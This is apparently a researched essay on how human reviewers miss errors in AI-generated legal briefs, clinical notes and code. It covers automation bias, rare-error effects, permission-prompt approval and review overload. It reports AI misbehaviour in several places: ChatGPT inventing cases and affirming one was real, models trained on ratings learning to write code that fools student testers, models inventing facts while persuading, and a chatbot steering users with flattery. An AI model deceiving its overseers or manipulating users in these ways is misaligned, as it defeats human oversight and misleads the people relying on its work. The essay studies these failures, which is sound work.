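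Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca, who had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years, read it for style and obvious mistakes but didn't look up the cases. Schwartz thought ChatGPT was a kind of search engine and didn't know it could make cases up. When he couldn't find one of the cases elsewhere, he assumed it was unpublished or hard to obtain. He also asked ChatGPT whether that case was real, and it replied that it was.

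Two lawyers, Schwartz and LoDuca, had read the brief that cited the invented cases, but LoDuca relied on Schwartz, who relied on ChatGPT. Avianca's lawyers needed to read the cases to answer them, and couldn't find them. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, ordered Schwartz and LoDuca to supply copies, and they filed texts that ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 he fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists ten invented decisions in this case.

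*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a lawyer in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute about legal fees, used an AI tool to revise a brief and filed it without verifying the citations. The cases in the brief were real, but some of the quotations and legal claims attributed to them were not, so someone who only checked that each case existed would have found nothing wrong. Ignorance of the danger can't explain the mistake, because the lawyer chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

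In January 2026, the other side told the court about the errors. The next day, the lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases in place. Brinsa points out that to correct those, someone had to open the decisions and compare them with the argument. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself.

Other lawyers have also failed to clean up a brief after a warning. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised not to repeat the error and then cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence". Masnick (2026) reports on lawyers for an American campaign group whose corrected brief contained more fake cases. Hearing about one fake case had not led them to find the rest, which is consistent with the discussion of "there exists" and "for all".

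Charlotin's database of hallucinations in legal filings held about 712 cases at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). New cases have become less frequent, falling from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models for the decline, and he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

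We can't use the database to measure how often lawyers miss invented material. Charlotin includes, with some exceptions, only cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, so errors that everybody missed don't appear. Hicks adds that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, who may have had no lawyer to review anything. Robert also cites a report that subtler errors may be replacing fake cases. If so, the count could fall partly because the remaining errors, like those in *Leiske v. Kidd*, are harder to find.

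### Missing content

Sorin and Klang (2026) write in *AI Scribe Safety* that omissions are hard to detect because notes don't show them. A reviewer who suspects a wrong dose knows which line to look up, but nothing in the letter prompts her to ask about a test it doesn't mention.

Omissions are also common. O'Kane and colleagues cite research on AI-written clinical notes that found invented content in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions affecting 3.45% of sentences in the consultation transcripts. A transcript is usually much longer than the note, so the difference in the number of errors is larger than the difference in rates. For example, a 200-sentence transcript and a 40-sentence note would have about seven omissions and 0.6 invented sentences at these rates. The researchers judged 44% of the inventions serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, but only 16.7% of the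 omissions. Even so, this example would have about 1.2 serious omissions and 0.3 serious inventions.

As models have improved, invented content seems to have fallen more than omissions. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 evaluation in which Grolleau and colleagues found invented content in 2 of 100 clinical summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, and omissions in 25. Kornblith had earlier found invented content in 42 of 100 summaries by GPT-4 and omissions in 47. The two studies used different records and judges, so this comparison is only suggestive.

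Song and colleagues found six omissions in their 50 drafts and looked for the same items in the notes that the six doctors had written by hand. The doctors had left them out in 21 of 36 notes, or 58%. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the items weren't important. It could also mean that doctors and the model tend to leave out the same things. In that case review wouldn't help much, because a doctor who wouldn't have thought of an item is unlikely to notice that it is missing.

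Editing didn't make the Seoul drafts more complete. Independent doctors rated the unedited drafts 4.34 out of 5 for completeness on average and the edited ones 4.23, while conciseness rose from 3.98 to 4.23. The editors evidently cut more than they added. A smaller analysis, meant to rule out the effect of doctors recognising drafts they had already seen, found no clear difference in completeness.

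Doctors writing on their own scored lowest for completeness, at 4.03. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated the AI's summary above a colleague's in 25 of 70 cases, and they liked, among other things, that those 25 didn't leave out important information. The Groningen drafts, though, were less complete than the doctors' letters. An AI draft can therefore be more complete than a doctor's, but that doesn't make its remaining gaps easier to see.

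Sometimes the source a reviewer checks against has the same gap as the draft. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* reports on staged medical consultations in Spanish and English in which the interpreter made 20 deliberate errors. Two AI tools carried over 67% and 78% of the interpreter's omissions into their notes. Such a note would match the memory of a doctor who speaks no Spanish, because she relied on the interpreter.

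A signed note also becomes a source. Sorin and Klang warn that if it leaves out that a patient was short of breath, the next clinician may not know that anybody discussed it. Other people and AI tools may then copy or summarise the note. A later reviewer who compares a new letter with the record will find that the two agree, because both leave out the symptom.

### Faults that appear only in use

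Hicks notes that AI's legal mistakes range from fake cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client. A brief can cite real cases accurately and still concede a point the client will need later, and perhaps nobody will notice until the opponent uses the concession.

Code has many faults of this sort, because a program has to handle situations that reviewers don't think of when they read it. Suppose a hospital's program calculates the last day of a course of tablets. A reviewer tries a seven-day course starting on 8 March and gets 14 March, which is right. But the program treats every month as having 31 days, so a patient who starts a seven-day course on 28 April gets 3 May as his last day, one day too early.

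Diomidis Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, gives several reasons why such faults are harder to see in code that a model wrote. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, a requirement he calls a control gate. When an AI writes the change and it passes the automatic tests, that requirement disappears. The reviewer may believe she understands the change when she doesn't, and nothing will correct her.

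People are bad at judging how well they understand things. Spinellis cites experiments in which students believed they understood devices such as sewing machines and can openers much better than they did. He thinks people could also overestimate how well they can explain how a program works.

He also argues that human faults are easier to spot than a model's. A programmer may forget a step or misread the task, and a colleague who thinks differently has a good chance of noticing. A model chooses likely tokens, so its faulty code tends to look like correct code. Often the code is missing something, such as a test or the instructions for handling an unusual input.

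This argument comes from general psychology, not from studies of people reviewing code. People make plausible mistakes too, and the error in Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem went unnoticed for eleven years. But the tests that reviewers write tend to miss unusual inputs, and some evidence shows what happens when developers train a model to pass those tests.

### Models trained on approval

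In 2024 it seemed that ordinary training might teach models to get errors past people. Developers commonly have people rate a model's answers, train a second model to predict the ratings, and then train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small models roughly this way, one on questions about long stories and one on programming problems.

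For the programming problems, the researchers first watched how students checked code. The students wrote 2.4 tests per program on average, and avoided large numbers and complicated text. The researchers therefore rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest of the available tests. Ten students then judged programs written before and after this training. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it. They approved 29.6% of the wrong programs from before the training and 47.9% of those from after it. The share of programs that were correct barely changed. The trained model had learned to write programs that worked on the students' tests and failed on other inputs.

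Later work has weakened the paper's broader claim. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Fluri, Chandna and Carroll inspected the original code and found that it cut the stories so short that the model couldn't have known the answer in about 87% of the examples. The scoring model never saw the stories, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good. When Fluri, Chandna and Carroll supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the misleading pattern disappeared.

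They reran only one version of the story task, without human reviewers. They didn't rerun the programming task, although they found that the software had cut off about a third of its problem descriptions. So the 2024 experiment is weak evidence that standard training makes models misleading. Its data on the students is still useful because, whatever made the programs faulty, the students approved nearly half of the wrong ones even though they could run them.

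Fluri, Chandna and Carroll also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that such training raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers trained models to persuade simulated listeners, and the models invented more facts as training went on. These results don't show how many of the errors a doctor or lawyer would miss.

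### What a finished draft hides

A letter doesn't show every choice its writer made. Suppose one entry in a patient's notes gives his kidneys as the reason for stopping ramipril, and another gives low blood pressure. If the draft letter mentions only his kidneys, the reviewer won't learn from it that the notes contain another explanation.

A reviewer can't tell which sources the model used. In Groningen, blood results reached the model only if somebody had mentioned them in a note. If a draft doesn't mention potassium, the result may have been normal, or the model may never have received it.

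The draft also doesn't show how uncertain the model was. Suppose that for the dose of amoxicillin, the model gives "500" a probability of 55% and "250" a probability of 40%. If it picks "500", the letter looks exactly as it would if the probability had been 99%. A doctor who was this unsure while writing the letter would know she was hesitating and could look up the dose.

Asking the model afterwards whether it invented anything may not help. In the 2026 experiments on persuasion, as the models invented more, they also became worse at recognising their inventions when the researchers asked about them.

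A human writer's style can help a reviewer find errors. Suppose 5% of a junior doctor's sentences are wrong, and half of the wrong sentences are awkward but only a tenth of the right ones are. About 21% of her awkward sentences are then wrong, compared with 3% of her smooth ones, so a supervisor with little time should start with the awkward ones. If a model has the same error rate but writes right and wrong sentences equally smoothly, 5% of its sentences are wrong whether they are smooth or awkward, so style doesn't help the supervisor find the errors.

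Feigh compares an AI model to a fast, polished intern who delivers good and bad work in the same confident voice. She cites research showing that people find material more credible when it is easy to read. O'Kane and colleagues warn that a fluent note with a serious error may get less scrutiny than a rough draft.

### When is the checking finished?

A doctor checking a draft, unlike one writing a letter, gets no clear sign that she has finished. When she finds an error, Feigh notes, she still has to correct it and check again.

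Checking a sample gives a reviewer less assurance than she might expect. If a report has 50 references and two are invented, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a 19% chance of finding a fake. She would have to look up 34 to have a 90% chance of finding at least one.

Rereading helps a reviewer catch only the errors she is able to notice. Suppose 20 of 100 drafts are faulty. Ten contain a wrong statement, which she has a 50% chance of noticing at each reading. The other ten omit a blood test that she would never think of. If she rejects every draft in which she notices an error and raises no false alarms, 15 of the 95 drafts left after one reading are faulty, or 15.8%. A second reading lowers the share to 13.5% and a third to 12.3%. Further readings can't bring it below 10 in 90, or 11.1%.

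Reviewers may be more likely to miss an error when errors of that kind are rare. Feigh points to airport security, where screeners miss rare threats more often than common ones because they easily conclude that a rare threat isn't there. If reviewers do the same, they will catch a smaller share of the errors as drafts improve and errors become rarer.

With a checklist, a reviewer at least knows when to stop checking. O'Kane and colleagues recommend one for dental notes that covers tooth numbers, left and right, diagnosis, consent, medication and omissions. If the hospital's list for discharge letters includes "blood tests after discharge", the doctor will probably notice that the draft doesn't mention the man's kidney test, but if nobody thought to include blood tests, she can tick every box and send the letter without it.

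## Why do people approve work they have not checked?

Reviewers sometimes approve work after barely reading it. Some trust machines too readily or avoid effort. Others may have correctly judged that checking takes more effort than it is worth to them. Reviewers who rarely see errors may also stop noticing the few that occur. Organisations need to know which of these is happening, because training in resisting bias won't change someone who skips checks for good reasons.

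### Permission to run a command

Programmers who work with AI agents do many small reviews. Besides writing text, an agent can act on a computer, for example by running commands or deleting files. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user for permission by default before most such actions. When it asks, the user reads the proposed command and allows or refuses it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Neither figure shows how many users read the commands, because if 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of them. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, although some may just prefer a different plan.

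In one experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once per session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% refused when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

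The experiment probably understates how well people check requests in their own work, because the testers had no files of their own to lose. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers from the start. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces the requests with an automatic check. That check blocked 89% of the same commands, and people refused only six that it let through. Still, these objections are unlikely to fully explain a catch rate as low as 13.6% for an obvious danger.

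Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off approval requests or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and files, and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever setup.py contains, so even a user who reads the request carefully doesn't know what she is approving unless she opens the file.

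Click records can't show why people approve work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work moving rather than from growing trust. To separate these causes, researchers have to change one condition at a time.

### Trust and effort

Research on automation bias comes partly from aviation. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied pilots who used automated cockpit systems. They distinguished errors of omission, in which pilots miss a problem because the system gives no warning, from errors of commission, in which pilots follow the system although other instruments contradict it. In one simulator study, pilots received a false warning of an engine fire and shut down a healthy engine.

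A doctor makes an error of omission if she forgets the kidney test because the draft doesn't mention it, and an error of commission if she approves the ramipril even though she remembers stopping it.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested what makes such errors more likely. They had 2,784 people on an online work platform check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each participant saw ten tables and, for each one, accepted the AI's figure or marked it as wrong. The researchers had written the "AI" figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

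To reject a figure, half of the participants only had to mark it as wrong, while the rest also had to type in the right one. This small extra task made people object less often, and they missed more errors. But this group also rejected fewer correct figures, so its overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%). In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants, the two groups were about equally accurate.

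The extra work therefore lowered both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. As the break-even calculation showed, that can be an advantage when most items are right and a missed error does little harm. In a hospital, a missed error can do serious harm, yet the software usually makes correcting a draft more work than approving it. A doctor can approve a letter with one click, but to correct the dose she has to open the drug chart, find the right figure and edit the text. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the items and another correct the ones the first group flags.

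A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable views of AI accepted more of the wrong figures. Sceptics rejected more figures, both correct and incorrect, but were more accurate overall. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

This doesn't mean a hospital should choose sceptics as reviewers. The test favoured suspicious people because four of the seven scored figures were wrong. Rejecting every figure without looking would have scored 57%, compared with 43% for accepting every figure. If only one figure in twenty had been wrong, false alarms would have lowered the sceptics' scores much more, and they might have done worse than less sceptical reviewers. The researchers also couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their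 results.

Several findings suggest that participants were not lazy. They spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the later tables, far longer than clicking through without reading would take. It made no difference whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong. Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth didn't help either, although the average participant could expect only about 7p from it.

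Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the rules printed at the bottom of the screen. Many who missed these last errors had probably checked the figure without seeing what was wrong with it. An organisation that finds a missed error can't tell from the approval alone whether the reviewer skipped the check or failed to recognise the error. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations either, because no group did the task without AI suggestions.

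Some people say openly that they wouldn't check. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, surveyed 63 users of a system that helps researchers review scientific literature. The system pauses at several points until the user makes a decision. Even so, 22 of the 63 said they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking. They said this after a short trial, and they might be more careful with a review under their own names.

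### When checking doesn't pay

An unbiased reviewer can also skip the checks. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) describes a worker who knows how reliable the AI is, weighs the pros and cons correctly, and chooses what is best for herself. She decides whether to give a task to the AI and, if she does, how hard to check the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself.

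The table lists the parts of the model in slightly simplified notation, with the values from Huang and colleagues' main example. The cost of doing the task depends on how efficient the worker is, and the value here, 2.5, is for a worker in the middle of their scale.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *d* | Probability that she gives the task to the AI | She chooses, from 0 to 1 |
| *s* | Effort she puts into checking, which is also what checking costs her | She chooses, from 0 to 1 |
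| *A* | Chance that the AI's work is right | 0.65 |
| *W* | Chance that her own work is right | 0.75 |
| *b* | What she gains if the final work is right | 8 |
| *ℓ* | What she loses if it is wrong | 6 |
| *R* | What it costs her to do or redo the task | 2.5 |
| *α* | Her ability to verify | From 0 to 1 |
| *φ* | Share of the AI's errors that she detects | 1 − 1/(1 + 2*αs*) |

Using the AI costs the reviewer nothing. Under the formula for *φ*, she detects no errors if she makes no effort, and she finds fewer errors with each further bit of effort than with the one before. This decline is plausible, since a reviewer finds the obvious mistakes first.

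Suppose she gives the task to the AI, so *d* = 1. The final work is right if the AI was right, or if the AI was wrong, she noticed, and her own attempt succeeded. The probability of this is

*A* + (1 − *A*) × *φ* × *W*

To decide how hard to check, she needs to know what a detected error is worth to her. Redoing the task costs *R*. With probability *W* it turns a loss of *ℓ* into a gain of *b*, an improvement of *b* + *ℓ*. A detected error is therefore worth (8 + 6) × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8. Since the AI is wrong in a share 1 − *A* of cases, her net gain from checking is

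(1 − *A*) × 8 × *φ* − *s*

When the AI is right 65% of the time, this is 2.8*φ* − *s*. Near zero effort, *φ* grows at a rate of 2*α*, so the first bit of effort raises 2.8*φ* by 5.6*α* for every 1 it adds to *s*. Checking is worthwhile if 5.6*α* is more than 1, which requires an ability *α* above about 0.18. Below that level, even the first bit of checking, which is the most productive, isn't worth the effort, so the worker does none.

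If the AI is right 95% of the time, the net gain from checking is only 0.4*φ* − *s*. Checking is then worthwhile only for someone with an ability above 1.25, but the scale ends at 1, so nobody checks.

For the best possible checker, with an ability of 1, the change looks like this:

| | AI right 65% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Effort she puts into checking | 0.68 | 0 |
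| Share of the AI's errors she detects | 58% | 0% |
| Final work that is right | 80% | 95% |

These figures come from the model, not from data about real workers. They show that a sensible person who checks carefully can stop checking altogether because the AI has improved, and that the work can then be better than it was when she checked it.

Her employer may still want her to check. In the same example, Huang and colleagues assume that the employer gains 14 from right work, loses 12 from wrong work, and bears 0.3 of the worker's costs. A detected error is therefore worth (14 + 12) × 0.75 − 0.3 × 2.5 = 18.75 to the employer. With the AI right 95% of the time, the employer would want an effort of 0.75 from her. She would detect 60% of the remaining errors, and the share of wrong work would fall from 5% to about 2.8%. She doesn't make that effort because she bears the whole cost of checking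 and gets only part of the benefit. In a hospital, much of the benefit goes to the patient, who isn't in the model.

AI can also make the work worse. For example, a worker with an ability of only 0.1 would be right 75% of the time if she did the task herself, while the AI is right 65% of the time. Handing the task over saves her 2.5 and lowers her expected results by 14 × 0.10 = 1.4, so she hands it over. Because checking isn't worthwhile for her, the share of work that is correct falls from 75% to 65%.

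Huang and colleagues show how to fit the model to real records, using data from one clinician who diagnosed 38 cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 cases, and the AI alone did so in 14 cases. With access to the AI's output, the clinician did so in 15 cases and took about a third less time. Under the model, these results imply that the clinician detected only about 9% of the AI's errors. But a difference of two or three cases could easily be chance, and the researchers don't present this as a test of their theory.

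The model leaves out false alarms, so checking can never do harm in it. Its basic form also assumes that workers know how reliable the AI is, but people seem to adjust only weakly to reliability. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten examples of an AI tool drawing diagrams, of which one, three or five were failures. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new task that paid $0.50 if it succeeded. Their average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21, respectively.

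If participants expected the tool to do as well as in the examples, the chance to use it was worth $0.45, $0.35 or $0.25. That is a drop of 20 cents from the best tool to the worst, but bids dropped by only 6 cents. Participants may have allowed for their own skill, since they had to write the tool's instructions themselves. Even so, the result is consistent with what Beck and colleagues found, that three wrong figures at the start didn't make people more careful. Workers who are slow to notice how good an AI is will check too little if it is bad, and more than the model predicts if it has become good.

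The model does help explain why testers approved dangerous commands. A tester who wiped an imaginary database lost nothing, so *ℓ* was close to zero for her, while each pause to read delayed her work. She would have had a reason to read the commands if the database had been real.

### Errors that hardly ever occur

People trying hard to find something still miss it when it is rare, and neither bias nor weighing the effort of checking against its benefits explains why. Psychologists have studied two versions of this problem.

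One reason is that vigilance declines over time. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals during long watches. He had people watch a pointer move around a dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed clearly more of these after the first half-hour. This result may not apply directly to a tired doctor checking a letter, because the letter stays on the screen and she can reread a sentence, whereas a double step is over in a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction for X-ray images, which remain visible until the expert moves on.

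People miss more targets when targets are rare, even in images that stay in view. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search pictures for a target and varied how often there was one. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in their study, people missed 7% of targets when half the pictures had one, and 30% when only 1% did.

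Later experiments found the effect with letters, mammograms, pictures of skin and road hazards. Expertise doesn't prevent it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and American airport screeners. Targets are even rarer in their real work than in Wolfe's experiment. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the share of targets well below 1% in both cancer screening and baggage checks.

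People who rarely find anything look at fewer objects in each picture and decide sooner that nothing is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. They also raise fewer false alarms. Much of the effect is therefore that they want more evidence before they say "yes", not that they have become less able to see.

The earlier calculation of when review does harm assumed that the catch rate and the false-alarm rate stay the same as drafts improve. If the low-prevalence effect holds for drafts, both rates fall, so a reviewer spoils less good work than the calculation implies.

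It is still better for errors to be rare than common. At Wolfe's rates, a searcher looking through 1,000 pictures misses 35 of 500 targets when targets are common and 3 of 10 when they are rare. Fewer are missed when targets are rare because there were few to begin with, and the searcher finds only 7 of them, compared with 465 when they are common.

Most of this research uses pictures, and finding a wrong dose in a paragraph is a different task from finding a knife in a suitcase. Anthropic's experiment comes close to a test with AI output, because each tester saw a single dangerous command among many harmless ones. Either declining vigilance or low prevalence could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, since a tester who had seen 50 harmless requests had both worked longer and learned that danger was rare.

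### Planting errors on purpose

If people miss errors because errors are rare, an organisation can make them more common by adding some deliberately. Airports do this with software that adds the image of a gun or a knife to the X-ray of a real bag. After the screener responds, the software displays a message that the threat was a test. A hospital could similarly put a wrong dose into five of every hundred drafts, as long as the software restored the right dose before any letter went out.

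Seeding errors lets an organisation measure the catch rate in ordinary work, which it otherwise can't do. But measuring one person's rate takes many seeded errors. If a doctor catches 12 of 20, her measured rate is 60%, but her true rate could easily be anywhere between 40% and 80%. The result also applies only to the kind of error the hospital planted, so to measure whether she notices missing information, the hospital would have to delete some blood tests too.

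There is less evidence that seeding makes people better at finding real errors. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing people to slow down. People detected more rare targets only when the researchers inserted short bursts in which targets were common and told people after each answer whether they were right. The bursts also increased false alarms.

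That side effect can be large when errors are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error, and that seeding raises a reviewer's catch rate from 70% to 80% and her false-alarm rate from 1% to 3%. She catches one more error but wrongly flags about 20 more good drafts. Whether seeding is worthwhile depends on how much more harm a missed error does than a false alarm.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* was also discouraging. It compared inserting test cases with having two people read each image, and found that the test cases didn't improve readers' ability to detect targets. Inserting test cases may still be worth trying where nobody can afford a second reader.

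Rewards can help if they are tied to finding the rare target. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when every target carried the same reward, although rarity influenced them more than reward did. The bonus in *Bias in the Loop*, however, went to the people with the highest overall accuracy, so it rewarded a correct "yes" as much as a caught error. Similarly, in the model of Huang and colleagues, more workers find it worthwhile to check if their employer can observe how much they check and pays them for it. Seeding errors in the work is one way for an employer to observe how much workers check.

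### More work than anyone can read

Even a conscientious reviewer with strong incentives has limited time. AI increases the amount of work to review without increasing the number of people who can read it.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double their output. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

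The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of people who reviewed them grew only 1.5 times. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received at least one comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. He and colleagues call reviews without comments silent approvals. For every 100 earlier pull requests, there were 310 later ones. If these shares apply to the company's whole volume, the pull requests divide roughly as follows.

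| What happened to the pull request | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A reviewer approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Nobody but the author reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests in total than before, but the typical reviewer still commented on only about three a month, while that person's silent approvals doubled. A reviewer may read good code and approve it without comment, but it would be a strange coincidence if the code had improved just enough to keep the typical reviewer at about three a month.

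When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to get through review. This suggests that reviewers ran short of time, rather than approving work more readily because AI wrote it.

Data from a wider range of projects agree with this in part. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 completed pull requests per quarter. A person other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of those without signs of AI use. For those with such signs, the share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so a small number of very productive people seem to account for it. Among the paper's "fleet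 operators", the share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, so their work was already reviewed less often before AI agents were in use. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines for every group, whether or not AI had written the code.

He and colleagues found that, despite much less scrutiny, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, known as reverts, stayed flat or fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because a team whose product kept breaking would have had to undo more of its work.

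The flat revert rate doesn't show that the missing reviews were useless. While human review shrank, the share of pull requests that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%, and that system may have caught faults that people no longer looked for. No part of the company kept its old level of human review while its output doubled, so there is no comparison group. Developers may also have used AI mainly for safer changes. Because output grew, the flat rate still meant more faults, and the number of reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times.

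Counting reverts also misses many of the problems that review is meant to prevent. Code can be insecure or hard to maintain for years before anyone has a reason to undo it. He and colleagues list defects, incidents and maintainability among the things their measures don't capture. Someone has to notice a fault before a developer can revert the change, and by April 2026 nearly a third of the company's changes had no human reviewer.

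## Does it help if the person works before seeing the machine's draft?

Even a reviewer with enough time and good reasons to check has a problem if she reads the draft first, because she sees an answer before she has thought of her own. Suppose the draft for the man with pneumonia includes a request that his family doctor test his kidneys in four weeks. The hospital doctor would have written "one week" if she had started from an empty page, but after reading "four weeks" she may decide this is a bit long and change it to three.

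Psychologists call this pull *anchoring*. People start from an answer they have seen and don't move far enough from it. *Answer-first review* is meant to prevent this by having the reviewer record her own judgement before she sees the machine's.

The order in which people see information seems to matter. In an experiment with about 290 people in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), some saw a number before the background information for an estimate, and others saw it afterwards. On average, those who saw the number first moved 51% of the way from it to the true value, and those who saw it later moved 68% of the way. If the number was 100 and the true value was 200, that would mean estimates of about 151 and 168. Both groups saw the number before they answered, so the experiment didn't test whether it helps to answer before seeing it.

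Anchoring also doesn't require any trust in machines, since a colleague's wrong mark seems to have swayed the Greek teachers too.

### Making people think first

Answer-first review is a kind of *cognitive forcing*, which means interrupting a quick judgement so that the person has to reason. Doctors tried this long before they had AI, for example by using checklists or making themselves rule out a second diagnosis. The results were mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which such training made mental health professionals more accurate on written cases, and another study in which it didn't reduce medical students' errors.

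Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. In an online experiment, they showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Sometimes participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. At other times they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, click a button to see it, or make their own choice first, with the option to revise it after seeing the suggestion.

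When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time. People who faced one of the three obstacles did so 27% of the time, and people without any AI did so 49% of the time. The obstacles worked about equally well, so choosing first had no clear advantage over waiting. The gap between 27% and 49% also suggests that many people who chose first had the right ingredient and then gave it up for the AI's wrong one.

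Across all questions, the obstacles made almost no difference (57% against 56%). Since they helped so much when the AI was wrong, they must have lowered people's scores by roughly five percentage points when it was right. Participants also found the versions with obstacles more complex. The more people liked or trusted their version, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong.

Later experiments with other kinds of forcing give no simple rule. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for a writing task. Before reading the draft, some answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some about what would happen if one step changed, some both, and some neither. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding mental effort, but participants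 thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. An organisation that picks the version its staff prefer may therefore miss the one that reduces over-reliance most.

In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that used flattery and other tricks to steer them. People with no protection followed 71.7% of its steered recommendations, while those who saw a warning at the right moment followed 53.7%. People who also had to write a reply to the warning showed no detectable benefit over those with no protection, but with only 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

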